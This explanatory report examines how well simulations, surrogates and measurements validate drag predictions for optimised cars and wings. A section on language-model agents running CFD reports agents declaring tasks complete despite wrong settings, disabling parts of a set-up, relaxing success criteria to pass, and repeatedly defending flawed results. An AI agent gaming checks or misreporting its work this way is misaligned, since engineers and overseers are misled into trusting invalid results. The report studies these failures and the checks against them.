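Good simulations can come close to measurements on familiar shapes. *DrivAerStar* (2025), a collection of simulated cars, gives a drag coefficient of 0.2749 for a standard research car with a fastback rear, 1.1% below the 0.278 measured in a wind tunnel. Researchers know this shape well and no optimiser had altered it, so the error could be larger for an unusual optimised car.

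Routine simulations can be much less accurate. According to *Use Of Digital Wind Tunnel For Improved Aerodynamic Prediction* (2026), car companies commonly simulate a stationary car in a large box of air, sometimes adding moving ground and rolling tyres. The results help engineers reduce drag but often differ significantly from wind-tunnel data. Part of the difference can arise because the car partly blocks the tunnel, which speeds up the air around the car. Engineers have to correct for this or include the tunnel's walls in the simulation.

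A surrogate trained on CFD reproduces the solver's errors. The surrogate in *A Data Fusion Framework for Grounding Aerospace Surrogate Model* (2026) matched CFD values for lift, drag and pitching moment with R² above 0.99 at speeds from Mach 0.70 to 0.85. But the shock's position in CFD differed from its position in the measured wing pressures, and the difference grew towards the outer wing. The paper used a limited set of wind-tunnel measurements to correct the predicted pressures. If a search then reshaped the wing, the shock would move and the correction might no longer apply.

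Published measurements of shapes optimised with learned models are rare. *AI shapes autonomous underwater “gliders”*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, reports some for an underwater glider designed with a neural surrogate. The glider's designers built a small two-winged version and tested it in a wind tunnel at several angles. The predicted lift-to-drag ratios were about 5% higher than the measured ones on average.

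A search that selects for high predictions is likely to pick a design whose performance is overestimated, but one glider isn't enough to tell whether selection caused this overestimate. The errors at particular angles could also be larger than the average. The team later tested printed gliders in a swimming pool and found them more energy-efficient than manually designed ones. This suggests that a surrogate with a moderate error can still lead to a better design.

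A search can also use measured drag. *A reduced-scale autonomous morphing vehicle prototype with enhanced aerodynamic efficiency* (2025) describes a shape-changing model car and reports its drag force over the generations of an evolutionary search. Measuring drag removes solver error, but the search still optimises only what the instruments measure.

Measurements on a small model may not apply at full size either. In the same study, raising the wind speed from 5.79 to 10.13 metres per second increased the drag on the basic model from 1.227 to 3.551 newtons. The drag grew by a factor of 2.89 and the square of the speed by a factor of 3.06, so the drag coefficient fell by about 5%. A full-sized car on a motorway has a far higher Reynolds number, so the coefficient could change again.

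On the road, engineers can let a car coast in neutral and record how quickly it slows. The force on it is roughly

F = F₀ + ½ρ × Cd × A × V²

where F₀ is friction in the tyres and bearings, which changes little with speed. Subtracting the forces at two speeds removes F₀:

Cd × A = 2(F₁ − F₂) / (ρ(V₁² − V₂²))

Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car decelerates at 0.298 m/s² when travelling at 30 m/s, and at 0.150 m/s² when travelling at 15 m/s. The forces slowing it are 447 and 225 newtons, which give a Cd × A of about 0.55 square metres.

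Wind makes small improvements hard to confirm this way. A headwind of 1 metre per second raises drag at 30 metres per second by almost 7%, about as much as the mirror-preserving optimiser saved. Averaging runs in both directions reduces the error to about 0.1%, but only if the wind stays steady.

Building the test object can reveal problems that don't show up in its drag. Builders would have spotted the hollow in NeuralFoil's version of the *Daedalus* airfoil as soon as they fitted the film, but only after paying for the ribs.

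### Standards for simulations and learned systems

ASME V&V 20, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives a method for comparing a simulation with an experiment. If S is the simulated value and D the measured one, the comparison error is E = S − D. The standard then combines the uncertainties in the numerical solution, the inputs and the measurement:

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

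The error caused by the model's equations probably lies between E − u_val and E + u_val. For the *DrivAerStar* fastback, E is 0.2749 − 0.278 = −0.0031. If the three uncertainties were 0.002, 0.001 and 0.002 (invented values), u_val would be 0.003 and the range would be −0.0061 to −0.0001. The solver would then probably be underestimating the drag by up to about 2%.

This result applies to one shape at one flow condition, and engineers have to judge how far it extends to others. An optimiser makes that judgement harder because it moves away from the tested shape. In the AIAA benchmark, the mesh error was far larger for some optimised airfoils than for the original.

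NASA-STD-7009, the space agency's standard for models and simulations, calls for analysts to assess factors including the quality of the input data, the evidence that the program solves its equations correctly and how well the results match reality, and to report their assessment to the decision-maker. NASA developed the standard after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. During that flight, engineers estimated the damage from a piece of insulating foam with a program calibrated on much smaller debris. The program predicted deep damage, but the engineers discounted the result, partly because the program usually overestimated damage. No optimiser or learned model was involved, but a drag predictor has a similar weakness when it is used on a car unlike those it was trained on.

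Aviation regulators have concentrated on learned systems that help operate aircraft or manage air traffic. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for assuring the safety of AI. In its paper, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a learned system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions and test the trained model on separate data. The FAA's roadmap distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service.

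Regulators deal with a drag predictor's mistakes mainly by certifying the finished aircraft, because the predictor is used only during design. Under the US rules for large airliners, a manufacturer must demonstrate performance and handling by flight tests, or by calculations that are based on test results and equally accurate. These tests should catch a wing that stalls dangerously early. But a wing with slightly more cruise drag than predicted could pass them and still use more fuel than the manufacturer promised.

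### Language-model agents that run simulations

Language models can now write the input files for a simulation, run the solver and report the drag, so a designer could use them to check designs as well as search for them. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) found that agents could handle two-dimensional flow around single obstacles, but concluded that three-dimensional and industrial work would need more development. *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (2026) reports a success rate of 44% on 16 expert-written OpenFOAM cases, up from a previous best of 25%. *CFDLLMBench* (2025) counts a run as successful only if it finishes, converges and comes close to a reference solution.

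A simulation with a wrong setting can finish without crashing and look like a valid check. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software, found 18 runs in which the agent declared the work done despite an undetected wrong setting or a loss of data when exporting the results. In some OpenFOAM tasks, the agent had switched off part of the set-up, but the solver still ran. One such setting fixed the pressure gradient at zero, although that gradient was supposed to drive the flow. The agents had checked the number of rows and the shape of the output files, but those checks can't reveal a wrong value.

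Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, tested whether completed simulations gave usable results on 30 tasks involving wind around buildings. Each task offered up to 60 points for complete files and records, and up to 40 for numbers that a separate program could recompute and compare with reference values. A basic agent earned at least 60 points on 28 tasks, but earned points for its numbers on only six.

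The researchers then added software that checked the agent's settings against the task's requirements and its reported numbers against the raw output, and sent errors back for the agent to fix. With the same language model, the agent earned numerical credit on 17 tasks. Written requirements and an isolated computing environment alone had made almost no difference, with an average score of 62.3 against 62.6 on the 28 tasks the researchers could compare. The agent evidently needed more than clear instructions, although the exact numbers are uncertain because each agent attempted each task only once.

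Having a language model judge the result is risky. In *CFD Forge*, Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani (2026) gave a model records of 36 simulation states, some with deliberately altered diagnostics. Judging alone, the model accepted 12 of the 13 detectable faults in all three repeats. When fixed numerical checks decided instead, none were accepted. The two set-ups used different prompts, and a simple rule did as well as the full system, so the test doesn't isolate the model's contribution.

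In one example, a simulation of turbulent flow around a cube, the solver finished and the average drag settled, but the sideways forces were still growing. The flow hadn't reached a steady pattern, so the drag value might not have been final, but a check on drag alone would have accepted it.

Fixed checks can miss faults that are obvious in a picture. In *AI CFD Scientist*, Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues (2026) had a model inspect images of the simulated flow, and it caught 14 of 16 planted failures that solver-level checks had missed. The results are compatible if an automated reviewer can reject a simulation but can't overrule a failed numerical check. Qu's system works this way. In one task, the fixed checks passed, but the language-model reviewer found that a heat setting at the ground contradicted the requirements, and the agent reran all three simulations.

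Agents can also game the task by changing it. Somasekharan's team forbids its agents from relaxing the success criteria or swapping the variable under study to make a failing case easier to run. In another experiment, the team's system refined a turbulence model for flow over a hill in 44 iterations, reducing its error in wall friction by 7.9%. The correction consists of patches at fixed positions along that hill, so there is little reason to expect it to work on a different shape without refitting, much as Drela's bumps suited only the conditions he had tested.

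An agent should not be the only judge of its own equations. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes an agent that modelled a chemical coating process but left out a factor that should have stopped the coating from growing once the surface was full. When the researchers questioned the odd results, the agent defended them three times, with increasingly sophisticated but wrong explanations. If an agent optimises a shape and also sets up the check, the same misunderstanding can affect the shape and the check.

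### What engineers can see

People often know requirements that nobody wrote into the objective. Drela knew that a wing needs room for its spars, and anyone can see that a car has lost its wheels. CFD can't detect these omissions, because a featureless shape may really have less drag, as Seiler and colleagues found. *NeuralFoil* presents its optimised airfoils as a starting point for experts to refine.

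Engineers can write some of this knowledge down before the search starts. Fan's team gave a language model access to safety studies, aerodynamics textbooks and confidential company documents. The model listed which parts of each car the search could change and by how much, and an image model located those parts in pictures of the car. For the sedan, they were the front edge of the bonnet, the bumper corners, the windscreen pillars, the spoiler lip and the underside at the rear. The limits protect cabin space and appearance mainly by keeping changes local, without testing each requirement separately. They can still omit rules that appear in no document.

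Some faults, such as the bumps on Drela's four-point jet airfoil, are too small to see in a picture of the shape, so a reviewer also needs plots of surface curvature and pressure.

Reviewers may also trust the software too much. Psychologists call this automation bias and have studied it mainly in aviation and medicine. An agent that explains its designs could make the bias worse, because a reviewer may find a well-argued physical account more convincing than a drag value alone.

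Engineers also have limited time to check designs. Neural Concept, a software vendor, claims in *From 50 to 1,500 evaluations a day* that its software let Jaguar Land Rover make that increase. At 1,500 a day, one person working eight hours would have 19 seconds for each design. Engineers can therefore review only the finalists, which may all share a fault, like the stubby aircraft that Fazliani's team got from every search method. Looking at a few shapes early could reveal such a problem before the search uses up the computing budget.

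A strange shape can also be a good one. The airfoils in the AIAA benchmark looked odd but greatly reduced drag under the equations the teams had agreed to use. A reviewer who rejects whatever looks unfamiliar will discard good designs along with bad ones. A specific objection is more useful, such as a requirement that the shape violates or a physical reason to doubt its drag. For the stubby aircraft, that reason came from the one-line formula for induced drag.

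The evidence for human review is mostly anecdotal. It shows that experts sometimes catch faults, but doesn't show how many they miss. Researchers could measure this by giving engineers a mix of sound and faulty designs, the way Oza's and Somasekharan's teams tested language models.

### Real-world consequences

The documented failures come from research and benchmarks. No accident, recall or costly redesign has a well-documented link to a flawed drag objective or an exploited drag predictor, but such cases may have gone unreported. A company that discovers the problem in a wind tunnel has little reason to publish it, and outsiders may never learn why a new model was late.

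Some failures could also reach customers without anyone recognising them. Suppose a company had built the SUV from Fan's first search without checking the predicted drag reduction, which was too large. The car would have driven normally and used less energy than the old one, but its range would have fallen slightly short of the forecast, and engineers might have blamed the tyres or the weather.
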